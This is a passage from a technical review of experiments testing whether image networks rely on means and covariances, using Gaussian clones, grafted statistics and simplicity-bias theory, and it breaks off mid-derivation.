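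In the third design, grafting, experimenters give airplane photographs the statistics of trucks, for example, and count "truck" as the correct answer. If the edit has no effect, the network keeps answering "airplane" and scores close to zero, well below the 10% it would get by guessing.

Belrose and colleagues give two criteria for a model that uses only statistics up to a given order $k$, such as means and covariances for $k=2$. The model must classify by these statistics when they are grafted from one class onto another, and it must do no worse when everything above order $k$ is deleted. Neither criterion alone is enough to show that a model relies only on these statistics.

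### An example with known answers

We can extend the coin-toss example so that we know exactly what each classifier uses. Each input has six coordinates, and the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The first five coordinates are fair coin tosses worth +1 or −1, subject to two rules, $x_1x_2 = y$ and $x_3x_4x_5 = y$. The sixth is a noisy hint, $x_6 = 0.5y + \text{noise}$, with standard normal noise. The label therefore appears three times, in a pair, in a triple and in a single coordinate.

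Four classifiers output +1 when their score is positive and −1 otherwise. The table gives their accuracy on real data and on a Gaussian clone fitted to each class. The last column gives the share of grafted inputs they assign to the target class.

| Classifier | Score | Real data | Gaussian clone | Grafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | $x_1x_2$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Triple | $x_3x_4x_5$ | 100% | 50% | 0% |
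| Single | $x_6$ | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Mixed | $x_3x_4x_5 + x_6$ | 93.3% | about 66% | 30.9% |

The pair classifier still works on the clone because it relies on a covariance. In class +1, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, so their covariance is 1 and they are also equal in the clone. Their product is therefore a square, which is positive. In class −1 they are opposites, so their product is negative.

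The triple classifier drops to chance for the same reason the three-pixel classifier did earlier. The single classifier is unaffected because $x_6$ is already Gaussian within each class. This classifier is right whenever the noise doesn't outweigh the hint, which happens with probability $\Phi(0.5) = 69.1\%$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable.

On real data, the mixed classifier's score is $1.5y$ plus noise, so the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(1.5) = 93.3\%$. On the clone, the product no longer carries information about $y$ and only interferes with the hint, so the accuracy must lie between 50% and 69.1%.

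We graft class +1 onto inputs of class −1 by flipping the sign of $x_2$ and adding 1 to $x_6$. The altered inputs follow the means and covariances of class +1, but each one's triple still multiplies to −1. The triple classifier gives them the old label every time, and the mixed classifier does so about two times in three.

The mixed classifier's two scores, 93% and 66%, are easy to misread on their own. Guessing already gives 50%, and only 16 of the 43 points above that level remain, so keeping 71% of its accuracy doesn't mean the classifier uses mostly means and covariances. The fall also doesn't show that the task requires higher-order statistics, since the pair classifier solves it perfectly with covariances. Part of the 27-point fall has another cause, so its size doesn't measure how much the classifier relies on the triple.

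### What suffices and what a model uses

The pair classifier's perfect score on the clone shows that covariances are enough to solve this dataset. This is true of the data whichever model is being tested, so it doesn't show that a particular model relies on covariances. The triple classifier, for example, ignores them.

Training on surrogates mainly tests whether the matched statistics are enough to learn the task, and the result depends on the model as well as the data. A network that can multiply its inputs could learn the pair rule from the clone and score 100% on the real data. A linear model can't multiply its inputs, so it could learn only the hint and would score 69.1%. Neither score would show which of the three cues a network trained on the real data picks up.

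This uncertainty remains even when researchers design the data themselves. *AttributionLab* (2023) gives the example of a network trained to recognise a square. Even if the network is always right, it might use the whole square, the straight lines or only the corners.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines a model's reliance on a variable as its average loss when the variable's values come from another randomly chosen example, divided by its ordinary loss. A ratio of 1 means no reliance. By this measure, with error rate as the loss, the mixed classifier relies on both the triple and $x_6$, but more on the triple. Its ordinary error rate is 6.7%. This rises to 37.9% when the whole triple comes from another example, a ratio of 5.7, and to 18.8% when only $x_6$ does, a ratio of 2.8.

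Fisher and colleagues also recommend finding the highest and lowest reliance among all models that predict about equally well. In the example, this range is as wide as possible because the pair and triple classifiers are both perfect and share no inputs. We therefore can't tell from a model's accuracy on real data which cue it uses.

A real example comes from natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained one model on the hypotheses alone. It was right 70% of the time on a standard dataset with these three labels, so the hypotheses contain strong accidental clues. A model trained on both sentences reached 91%. Many researchers had taken high scores from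 hypothesis-only models as a sign that models trained on both sentences also ignore the premise.

Srikanth and Rudinger tested this by rewriting 300 premises by hand. They chose examples that a simpler model had already got right and changed each premise so that a different label became correct. For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted the original premise, in which she was in a green field. In the new premise, she sits on the ox in the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer and nearly always be wrong. The model trained on both sentences was right in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, but in only 42% for the change from "neither" to "implies". So the model does use the premise, though not reliably for every label change.

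*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated the comparison with more tasks and datasets and found that models trained on full inputs sometimes depend on the partial clue, so the earlier result doesn't hold for all models.

### From a fall in accuracy to reliance

The usual argument from a low score on surrogates has five steps:

1. The model is less accurate on the surrogates than on real data.
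2. The surrogates differ from the real data only in lacking the removed statistics.
3. So the loss of those statistics caused the fall.
4. If losing a statistic makes a model less accurate, its correct decisions on real data depended on that statistic.
5. So the model relied on the removed statistics.

Step 1 is a measurement, but step 2 is a claim about how the experimenters built the surrogates, and it is never quite true. In the example, the clone removes the three-way product, but it also replaces coordinates that were always +1 or −1 with values such as 0.3 or −1.7, which did not appear in the classifiers' training data. A single accuracy score cannot separate the effect of removing the product from the effect of adding unfamiliar values.

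A Gaussian clone removes all structure above second order at once. Even if a fall in accuracy shows that the model relies on some of that structure, we can't tell which higher-order property mattered.

The main objection is that surrogates are unlike anything in the training data, and this novelty alone might explain the fall in the model's score. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They tested ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they replaced a random 90% of the input with a constant colour, the network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed was still there, but the first network couldn't use it in that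 form.

A simulation by Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, is a counterexample to step 4. The outcome was $x_1$ plus a little noise, and a second variable $x_2$ had no effect on it but was strongly correlated with $x_1$. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and then shuffled $x_2$ among the examples. This paired high values of one variable with low values of the other, which was rare in the training data. The trees' predictions for these pairs were based on distant training examples, so $x_2$ seemed important when it wasn't. Hooker and Mentch compare this to measuring the importance of pregnancy from a model's predictions for pregnant men. Linear models didn't have the problem, because they apply the same rule everywhere.

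Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject part of the objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for a given trained model, there is no doubt that replacing the features caused the fall in score. A model that was familiar with the altered inputs would be a different model. They are right about the cause, but replacing features both removes information and makes the input unfamiliar, and a claim about reliance concerns only the effect of removing information.

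Their own concern is that a model's answers to unfamiliar inputs depend on things it didn't learn from data, such as its random starting weights. They imagine a model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, an analyst replaces it with a mask symbol that never appeared in training. Every importance score then depends on the model's answer to that symbol, which no training example shaped.

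A simple check for surrogate tests is to train several networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. If their scores are similar on real data but vary widely on the surrogates, the surrogate scores partly reflect chance. If the surrogate scores are also similar, the novelty of the surrogates may still affect all the networks in the same way, so passing the check doesn't rule out a problem.

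### Retraining and realistic alterations

Hooker and colleagues responded to the problem with a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It removes the pixels that some method rates as most important from both the training and the test images, then trains new networks and measures their accuracy. Because the new networks are trained on altered images, the altered test images are no longer unfamiliar. But as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, this means they are evaluating a different model from the one they set out to explain.

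Retraining with surrogates means training and testing on the clone, which again tests sufficiency. In the example, a network retrained on the clone could learn the pair rule and score 100%. We might then conclude that the clone had removed nothing important, even though the original triple classifier had lost its only cue.

One of Hooker and colleagues' own tests shows the same difference. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and removed the other twelve first. A linear model quickly became less accurate without retraining, but when they retrained it, its accuracy held until they began removing the informative features. The original model may have relied on features that a retrained model can do without, although Hooker and colleagues treat the result without retraining as an error. All 16 features contained the same random disturbance,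 and a linear model can use the twelve uninformative ones to estimate it and subtract it from the other four.

Hase and colleagues propose, as a compromise, showing the model altered inputs from the start of training. They doubled each training batch by adding copies of the texts with most of the words removed. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, and one model could then handle both kinds of input. In a surrogate test, though, this would mean training the network to label Gaussian clones, and it might learn to use covariances it would otherwise have ignored.

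Another approach keeps the altered inputs realistic. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that shuffling features freely can create impossible combinations, such as a child who is retired. Its method changes a feature only to values that are plausible given the other features. The altered data have exactly the same distribution as the originals if an assumption about how the features depend on each other holds. For images, researchers can use a generative model to fill in the replaced parts, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that they then have a second model to validate.

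Requiring realistic values can also hide what a model relies on. In the example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ determine the label, so any realistic new values for the triple must still multiply to that label. The triple classifier would never make a mistake, and the test would wrongly indicate that it doesn't rely on the triple.

The opposite error, crediting a variable that the model does not use, can also occur. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years. Its inputs included age and waist size but not body mass index. A method that accounts for correlations in the data still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it is related to variables the model did use. Chen and colleagues conclude that analysts must choose between explanations that are true to the model and those that are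 true to the data. Reliance is a property of the model, so tests of it can hardly avoid some unrealistic inputs when cues are redundant.

### Controls that are equally strange

If surrogates have to be strange, we can compare them with other inputs that are just as strange but still contain the cue. In the example, we can build a perfect control. We take a real input and multiply each coordinate of the triple by the absolute value of a fresh standard normal number. We then multiply both $x_1$ and $x_2$ by the absolute value of one more such number, which they share. The results have the same means, covariances and single-coordinate distributions as the clone, but the signs haven't changed from the real input, so the triple still gives the right label.

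The triple classifier scores 100% on this control and 50% on the clone, so its fall is entirely due to the missing cue. The mixed classifier scores 93% on real data, about 79% on the control and about 66% on the clone, so about half of its 27-point fall is due to the unfamiliar values. The product of three normally distributed numbers is usually much smaller than 1 in magnitude, so even with the right sign it adds too little to the score to outweigh the noise.

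The cue in a photograph can't be specified so precisely, and the controls are rougher. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) compares removing selected content with making the same number of random deletions. But removing equal amounts doesn't guarantee equal damage. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) erased 90% of each image in a collection of bird photographs, choosing the pixels without any information about the network. Retrained networks were still 62% accurate when the erased pixels were scattered, but only 5% accurate when they formed one solid rectangle. A control therefore has to match the form of the alteration as well as its amount.

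### Removing a cue by degrees

Experimenters can also weaken a cue step by step and measure where accuracy falls. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues cut photographs into square patches and shuffled them. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its original accuracy with a 3 × 3 grid, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid. The damage comes when the patches become too small to hold recognisable parts of an object. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't ruin the network's performance, since the 3 × 3 images also look unnatural.

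But the finer grid is also stranger, with ten artificial seams instead of four. Burgert and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe that includes stronger augmentation, which means training on randomly altered images. It kept 62% of its accuracy on the 6 × 6 grid. This second network may rely less on small parts of objects, or it may just be more used to altered images. When accuracy holds up under mild but obvious alterations, graded removal makes the novelty explanation less likely. It can't rule that explanation out, because images usually become stranger as more information is removed.

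### Predicting a particular wrong answer

Grafts provide better evidence because a model that relies on the grafted statistics should make a specific mistake, such as labelling an airplane with the statistics of a truck "truck". If the model made mistakes only because the images were strange, it would have no special reason to choose that label. It might answer at random or give every strange image the same label. Either way, with all ten target classes equally common, it would choose the target about 10% of the time. Belrose and colleagues found that one type of network chose the target class for over 40% of the edited images after about 1,000 training steps, which strangeness can't easily explain.

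Conversely, if the network still answers "airplane" when photographs of airplanes have been given the means and covariances of trucks, it must be using other information in the images. This is more direct evidence that the network uses higher-order statistics than a fall in accuracy on a Gaussian clone, because the network gives a specific and correct answer to a picture that still looks largely natural.

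One complication is that the linear map that changes the covariances mixes the pixel values, so it also alters higher-order statistics to some extent. Another is that a graft puts cues in conflict, so it measures which one the model follows. Burgert and colleagues point out that in tests combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, a model may follow the more conspicuous cue and still depend on the other in ordinary images. The mixed classifier follows the triple in 69% of grafts, but it also relies on the hint, since scrambling $x_6$ in real data raises its error rate almost threefold.

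Scores below chance need a separate explanation. Belrose and colleagues often saw accuracy on surrogates drop below 10% late in training. With ten equally common classes, a network whose answers are unrelated to the surrogate's class has an expected accuracy of exactly 10%. A score clearly below that means the answers do depend on the class, but in a way that makes them wrong more often than chance. The network still responds to the low-order statistics but doesn't associate them with the right labels.

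### Why success is ambiguous too

A high score on surrogates shows that a model can use the remaining statistics, but not that it does so when the full input is available. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave language models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 was right 55.7% of the time on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. This score doesn't show that GPT-5 ignores the question and relies on superficial clues in the options when it is given both.

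The models' written reasoning suggests otherwise. They sometimes used superficial clues, such as picking the odd one out, but they often tried to infer the missing question. On ARC, when a model guessed a question, its guess matched the meaning of the real one 83% of the time if it then chose the right answer, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it as soft evidence. Still, a model has no reason to reconstruct a question it can already see. Language models can also learn the patterns of artificial text while they read it, which improves their scores for reasons that may have little to do with how they process ordinary text.

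A model can score perfectly on surrogate data without using the matched statistics on real data. For the coin-toss data, a fifth classifier could use the triple whenever its coordinates are exactly +1 or −1, and the pair otherwise. It would score 100% on both the real data and the Gaussian clone. By the second of Belrose and colleagues' criteria, it uses nothing beyond means and covariances, yet on real data it uses only the triple. A graft leaves the triple's coordinates at +1 or −1, so the classifier keeps the original label every time and fails the first criterion.

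## Do image models use more than means and covariances?

Trained image networks use more than means and covariances, but early in training they seem to use little else. The main evidence comes from experiments on small pictures, mostly CIFAR-10, including those by Refinetti and colleagues and Belrose and colleagues introduced earlier. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt tested a model that removes noise from images instead of labelling them.

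### Training on increasingly realistic clones

Refinetti and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on four datasets, starting from the same initial weights each time. The first two were CIFAR-10 and its Gaussian clone. They generated the third with ten generative adversarial networks (GANs), training one for each class. A GAN pairs a network that generates images with one trained to distinguish them from real ones. The fourth was cifar5m, which other researchers had sampled from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and labelled with a separate classifier.

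They used generative models because an exact third-order clone, with nonzero cumulants up to third order and zero cumulants above that, cannot exist. A distribution's cumulants are either all zero above second order, as in a Gaussian, or nonzero at infinitely many orders.

Ordinary GANs produced realistic images whose covariances, and sometimes means, didn't match those of real images. Refinetti and colleagues therefore used a variant called the Wasserstein GAN, whose images came close on both. A ResNet18 that was 94% accurate on real photographs labelled 80% of these images correctly. The cifar5m images are better still. A ResNet18 trained on them was 89% accurate on real photographs, compared with 95% for one trained on real photographs.

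The network trained on the Gaussian clone kept up with the normally trained one for about 50 steps. The network trained on the GAN version kept up for about 1,000 steps, and the one trained on the cifar5m version for about 2,000. Each step updates the weights once, using a batch of 128 images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 50 steps cover about an eighth of one pass through the data and 2,000 steps cover about five passes, while the full training run had 200 passes.

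Refinetti and colleagues found the same order in a simple two-layer network, a small convolutional network called LeNet, a much deeper one called DenseNet121, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches and has no convolutions. Small random starting weights might favour simple statistics, so they also retrained a ResNet18 that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. It learned faster and ended up more accurate, but the networks trained on the various clones fell behind in the same order.

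Only the two-layer network did better on real photographs in the long run after training on the Gaussian clone than after training on the GAN images. It apparently gained little from the extra structure in the GAN images and lost more from their less precise means and covariances. LeNet already did better after training on the GAN images.

The 50-step figure also depends on how accurate the clone was. Refinetti and colleagues describe drawing each colour channel from its own Gaussians, which would leave out the correlations between colours, and clipping values outside the valid range. With a more exact clone, the match might have lasted longer.

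A poor clone may also explain the less clear result on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The two-layer network and LeNet again did equally well at first on real images and on the Gaussian clone, but the deeper networks' results on the two diverged very early. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, and each colour channel has 1,024 pixels. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 images has zero variance in more than half of the 1,024 directions, so the clone lacks much of the variation in the real class. Alternatively, deep networks may start using more than means and covariances sooner when the task is harder.

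### Testing a normally trained network

Belrose and colleagues trained their networks on real images only, saved copies at intervals and tested every copy on surrogates. They used CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and CIFARNet, their own set of 64 × 64 photographs in ten classes similar to those of CIFAR-10. They trained five sizes each of ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, and Swin Transformer V2. Each run had 65,536 steps, or about 168 passes through CIFAR-10. They also trained a third type of network, RegNet-Y, with a different optimiser to check that the results didn't depend on the choice of optimiser.

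During training, accuracy on the surrogates rose and then fell. It peaked first on images with independently sampled pixels, which match little more than the means. It peaked later and higher on Gaussian samples, and later still on second-order images with valid pixel values. By the end of training, accuracy on the surrogates had often dropped below chance.

On some datasets, a few networks were briefly more accurate on the images with independently sampled pixels than on real images. This can happen because random variation in independent pixels tends to cancel when many pixels are combined. Suppose the average brightness of two classes differs by 0.02 at each of 3,072 positions, every value has a standard deviation of 0.25, and a classifier adds up all the values. With independent pixels, it is right about 99% of the time. In real photographs, large areas tend to be bright or dark together.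 If every pair of values has a correlation of 0.3, the same classifier is right only 53% of the time.

Surrogates can therefore be easier than photographs for a network that uses class means, so the height of a peak doesn't measure how much of the network's accuracy on real photographs comes from the matched statistics. The rise and fall is more informative because the surrogates stay the same and only the network changes.

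Network size made very little difference to these curves, but image size may matter more. The networks reached a somewhat lower peak on second-order surrogates of CIFARNet than on those of CIFAR-10, and Belrose and colleagues suggest that networks may learn to use higher-order statistics sooner when images have more pixels.

### Handwritten digits and house numbers

Accuracy barely falls on surrogates of MNIST and Fashion MNIST, probably because means and covariances are enough to generate realistic images of their classes. MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, so a given pixel covers much the same part of every 7, and pixels along a common stroke vary together. People can recognise the digits in surrogates with these statistics, and a fully trained network can classify them too.

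A network that relies on the shapes of strokes can still score highly on MNIST surrogates, because they largely reproduce those shapes even though the method does not explicitly match them. In CIFAR-10, a cat can appear anywhere in the frame, in many poses and colours, and surrogates with matching means and covariances look nothing like cats.

SVHN also shows digits, but none of the networks ever did better than chance on its first-order surrogates. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to the great variety of colours, fonts and backgrounds. For example, a white 7 on a dark wall and a dark 7 on a white wall average out to plain grey. Covariances preserve more of the digit, because the pixels along its strokes are still bright or dark together. The second-order SVHN images are partly legible, though less so than the MNIST ones.

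### Following the grafted statistics

Accuracy might have fallen late partly because the surrogates look unfamiliar, so the results on grafted photographs are important. When Belrose and colleagues gave photographs the pixel distributions of another class, all the networks tended to choose that class between about step 16 and step 4,096, most strongly around step 512. The peak of over 40% mentioned earlier was for ConvNeXt at about step 1,024, when both means and covariances were changed.

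Even at its peak, though, the network gave more than half of these images some other label. A network at that stage also mislabels many unedited photographs, so its accuracy on those at the same step would be a fairer comparison than 100%. The result shows that means and covariances strongly influenced the network's early decisions, but it doesn't show that the network used nothing else.

In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) ran a similar test on textures. They trained a two-layer network to tell small patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on patches that combined the Fourier amplitudes of one fabric with the phases of the other. A texture has the same statistics everywhere, so only its phases carry higher-order structure. When the network first began to improve, it did about as well on the mixed patches as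 on the originals if the correct answer was the fabric that supplied the amplitudes. Later it did worse on the mixed patches because it had begun to use the phases.

### Removing noise

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to real images and trains a network to predict that noise. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes the noise that the network predicts. Training needs no class labels, so Bardone and colleagues could test whether the same order appears without a classification task.

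Researchers trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that outputs an image, on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. They tested it on real photographs and on two synthetic clones of the whole dataset: a mean-only clone, which matched the mean, and a full Gaussian clone, which matched the mean and covariance. At first, the network's prediction error was the same on all three. It then stopped improving on the mean-only clone but kept improving equally on the other two. After about 1,000 steps, or two passes through the data, its error became lower on real photographs than on the full Gaussian clone.

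We expect this early agreement from a network that is still close to linear. A linear denoiser's squared error depends only on the pixel means and the averages of pairwise pixel products, so it must be the same for real images and a perfect Gaussian clone. Once the two errors differ by more than chance, the network must be doing something nonlinear that benefits from higher-order statistics.

*Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (2025) trained linear classifiers on diffusion model images from 20 ImageNet classes, at 64 × 64 pixels, and on Gaussian samples fitted to the same classes. Test accuracy was the same for both kinds of data over a range of training set sizes. The images also contained higher-order structure, but the linear classifiers gained no accuracy from it.

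Bardone and colleagues repeated their experiment with 100,000 faces from CelebA, reduced to 80 × 80 greyscale pixels. The curves were noisier but showed the same sequence. In both experiments, the diffusion models' performance on the less realistic clones levelled off, whereas the classifiers became worse on low-order surrogates. This may be because diffusion models train throughout on heavily noised images, which are nearly Gaussian and so resemble the clones.

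### Training without low-order differences

If networks depend so much on means and covariances early in training, making these statistics the same in every class should slow learning. Quirke and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*. They measured learning speed by the area under the curve of loss on held-out images against the number of training images, where a larger area means slower learning.

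When they removed only the differences between class means, every type of network learned more slowly. They then adjusted the CIFAR-10 images directly until the means and covariances held almost no class information, but kept the pictures recognisable. On a version of the dataset with standardised pixel values, the area grew by 40% for a plain fully connected network and 55% for LeNet, but by only 14% for Swin and less than 6% for ConvNeXt. The modern networks evidently didn't need these statistics to learn the classes, even though networks of the same types use them early on when they are available.

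Quirke and Belrose also tried a more exact method, which equalises the covariances by applying a different linear map to each class. It slowed learning in ConvNeXt and Swin at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss fell sharply, to below its level on unedited images. Each map distorts the range of possible pixel values differently, so the edited images contain new clues to their class, which the networks had learned to use.

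Belrose and colleagues used the same kind of map for grafting. Their networks never trained on edited images, so they could not have learned which distortion went with which class. Anyone who trained a network on grafted images would have to rule out that it had learned this association.

### Early and late in training

The equal accuracies that Refinetti and colleagues found could have come from different cues, but the other experiments make that less likely. Networks trained normally on real images also do well on low-order surrogates early in training, and they often classify otherwise natural photographs according to the means and covariances grafted onto them. In the denoising experiments, which used no labels, networks also learned low-order statistics first.

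The grafts provide the best evidence about fully trained networks. These networks' predictions no longer follow the edited statistics, so they must be using other information in the images.

The times are harder to reconcile. In one experiment, a network trained on the Gaussian clone kept up with one trained on real images for only about 50 steps, while in another, grafted covariances had their greatest effect at about step 1,024. One reason is that the training recipes differed. Belrose and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 2,000 steps, so their networks changed slowly at first. The two numbers also measure different things. The network trained on real images pulls ahead as soon as it gains anything from higher-order statistics, but it may still be improving its use of covariances then, so the stages probably overlap.

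These experiments also don't identify which higher-order statistics matter. The GAN images and cifar5m probably differ in their third-order cumulants, yet networks trained on them performed equally well on real photographs long after networks trained on the Gaussian version had fallen behind. Refinetti and colleagues infer that only part of the third-order structure affects the network at that stage.

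### Larger images and models

Independent replication is limited, since Goldt is an author of the clone, denoising and texture studies, and Belrose of the surrogate and erasure studies. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still cites the paper by Refinetti and colleagues for the general claim that networks learn low-order statistics first. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, describes this work as a promising foundation for scientific theory. It also suggests that this learning order may come from the data, if patterns that low-order statistics can explain are more common in the images people collect.

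Two studies have come closer to standard ImageNet training. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) followed the first-layer filters of AlexNet, ResNet18 and DenseNet121 through 50 snapshots of training, but measured their responses to patches of real photographs and used no surrogates. Ricci and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes. Learning started later when they made all Fourier amplitudes equal, and sooner when they gave every image the same average amplitudes. This shows how amplitudes affect the speed of learning from phases, but not when a network trained on ordinary photographs starts to use amplitudes and when it starts to use phases.

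Refinetti and colleagues left ImageNet for later work because it would have required generative models for 1,000 classes. A Gaussian clone is also difficult to build at full image size. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values, so each class has about 11 billion distinct covariances, which take up some 45 gigabytes. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per class, so the estimated matrix would have zero variance in more than 99% of directions. Refinetti and colleagues suggest building clones from correlations between patches or between a network's features instead of between individual pixels.

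The networks were also small, with at most about 49 million parameters (adjustable weights) in the Swin models Belrose and colleagues tested, whereas the largest current vision models have billions. Model size made little difference within the range they tested, but it is unclear from the results on CIFARNet and CIFAR-100 whether the early stage gets shorter with larger images or more classes. None of these experiments included models trained on pairs of images and captions instead of a fixed list of classes.

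## Why do networks learn simple statistics first, and when do these suffice?

Refinetti and colleagues generalized the order they saw on CIFAR-10 into a conjecture called the distributional simplicity bias. Under this conjecture, a classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) first separates its inputs by low-order statistics, then by increasingly high-order ones as training continues. SGD, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly draws a few examples and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on them.

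### A single neuron

Refinetti and colleagues derived the order for one neuron. It computes a score $\lambda = w\cdot x$ from its weights $w$ and outputs $\sigma(\lambda)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function. The labels $y$ are +1 and −1, the two classes are equally common, and they share a covariance $\Sigma$. Their means are $m/2$ and $-m/2$, so $m$ is the difference between them. With squared error as the loss, training moves the weights on average in the direction

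$$\dot w \propto \mathbb{E}\big[(y-\sigma(\lambda))\,\sigma'(\lambda)\,x\big].$$

The derivation expands $\sigma$ around zero and keeps one more term at a time. We assume $\sigma(\lambda)\approx\lambda$ for small scores to shorten the algebra. While the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero and only $\mathbb{E}[yx] = m/2$ remains, so the weights grow in the direction of the difference between the class means.

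As the scores grow, the next term starts to matter:

$$\dot w \propto \tfrac12 m - \big(\Sigma + \tfrac14 mm^\top\big)w.$$

The weights stop changing when the right-hand side is zero. Since $mm^\top w$ is always a multiple of $m$, $\Sigma w$ must then also be a multiple of $m$, which gives $w\propto\Sigma^{-1}m$. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that corrects for noise shared between pixels. Suppose both classes are Gaussian, with two pixels that have variance 1 and covariance 0.8 in each class, and the class means differ by 2 in the first pixel and not at all in the second. A classifier with weights proportional to $m$ uses only the first pixel and is right 84% of the time. Fisher's discriminant subtracts 0.8 times the second pixel from the first, which cancels much of the noise, and is right 95% of the time.

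Covariance plays a different role here than it did for the pair classifier in the coin example, where the two classes had different covariances. Here both classes have the same covariance, so covariance alone gives no information about the label.

Terms with products of two weights add no new direction. With three weights, the fourth moment enters. After separating out the parts that come from means and covariances, Refinetti and colleagues obtain the resting condition

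$$c_1 m = c_2\,\Sigma w + c_3\,K[w,w,w],$$

where $K$ is the fourth cumulant within the classes, multiplied by $w$ three times. For Gaussian classes $K$ is zero and the neuron stays at Fisher's discriminant $w_F$. If the classes are slightly non-Gaussian, the first correction is proportional to $-\Sigma^{-1}K[w_F,w_F,w_F]$.

In the test data, each class fills a rectangle in the first two coordinates, and all other coordinates are noise. A straight line separates the rectangles, but Fisher's discriminant does not find it. A uniform variable with variance $s^2$ has a fourth cumulant of $-1.2s^4$. For rectangles with sides along the axes, the correction therefore gives coordinate $i$ a weight proportional to $m_i^3/s_i^4$, compared with $m_i/s_i^2$ for the discriminant. This favours the coordinate that separates the classes, where they are far apart relative to their spread. The correction points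 in the wrong direction if the raw fourth moment is used instead of the cumulant.

The trained neuron followed this sequence and ended with no errors. Neurons trained on Gaussian clones stopped earlier, at the difference of means if the clone matched only the means, and at Fisher's discriminant if it also matched the covariance. The statistics that set the direction of the boundary changed during training, but the boundary was always a straight line, so the neuron did not progress from simple functions to complex ones.

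The calculation assumes small scores, equal covariances and nearly Gaussian classes. Refinetti and colleagues say it does not easily extend even to two-layer networks.

### Expected loss as a sum over moments

Belrose and colleagues offer a more general but less rigorous argument. They treat the loss as a function $\mathcal{L}(x)$ of the input, expand it around the mean input $\mu$ and average over the data:

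$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(x)] = \mathcal{L}(\mu) + \frac12\sum_{i,j}\partial_i\partial_j\mathcal{L}(\mu)\,\Sigma_{ij} + \frac16\sum_{i,j,k}\partial_i\partial_j\partial_k\mathcal{L}(\mu)\,M_{ijk} + \dots$$

Here $M_{ijk}$ is the average product of three deviations from the mean. Each term multiplies a moment of the data by derivatives of the network. If the first few terms give the loss accurately, the network's average loss depends on the data only through the moments in those terms.

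A one-pixel example shows how training can change this. Let the pixel $x$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the loss be $e^{ax}$, where $a$ is a weight. At $a=1$, the variance adds 0.5 to the average loss and the fourth moment adds 0.04. If training raises $a$ to 6, the variance adds 18, the fourth moment 54 and the sixth moment 65. A Gaussian pixel with the same mean and variance has an average loss of 1.65 at $a=1$, close to the original pixel's 1.54. At $a=6$, the Gaussian pixel's average loss is 66 million and the original's is 202.

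The expansion requires a loss with derivatives of every order and a series that converges over the range of the data. It also requires inputs with finite moments, which bounded pixel values guarantee. Many networks use the ReLU function, which has a kink at zero, so their loss fails the first requirement. Belrose and colleagues reply that smooth functions can approximate ReLU arbitrarily closely. But closer approximations have larger higher derivatives near the kink, and the argument works only if those derivatives are modest.

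Another difficulty is that a CIFAR-10 image has 4.8 billion distinct third-order moments, about a thousand times as many as covariances, so even small terms could add up to a large total. Belrose and colleagues expect the moments to shrink fast enough at higher orders to offset this if pixels are independent, but pixels in a photograph are not independent. They also only suppose that the terms become important from low order to high as training proceeds, so the expansion makes the simplicity bias plausible but does not prove it.

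### How much more data the higher orders need

Neither argument gives the amount of data each stage takes. For that, researchers use artificial data with one pattern of each kind. The mixed cumulant model, which Bardone and Goldt introduced in *Sliding down the stairs* (2024), generates inputs with $d$ coordinates as

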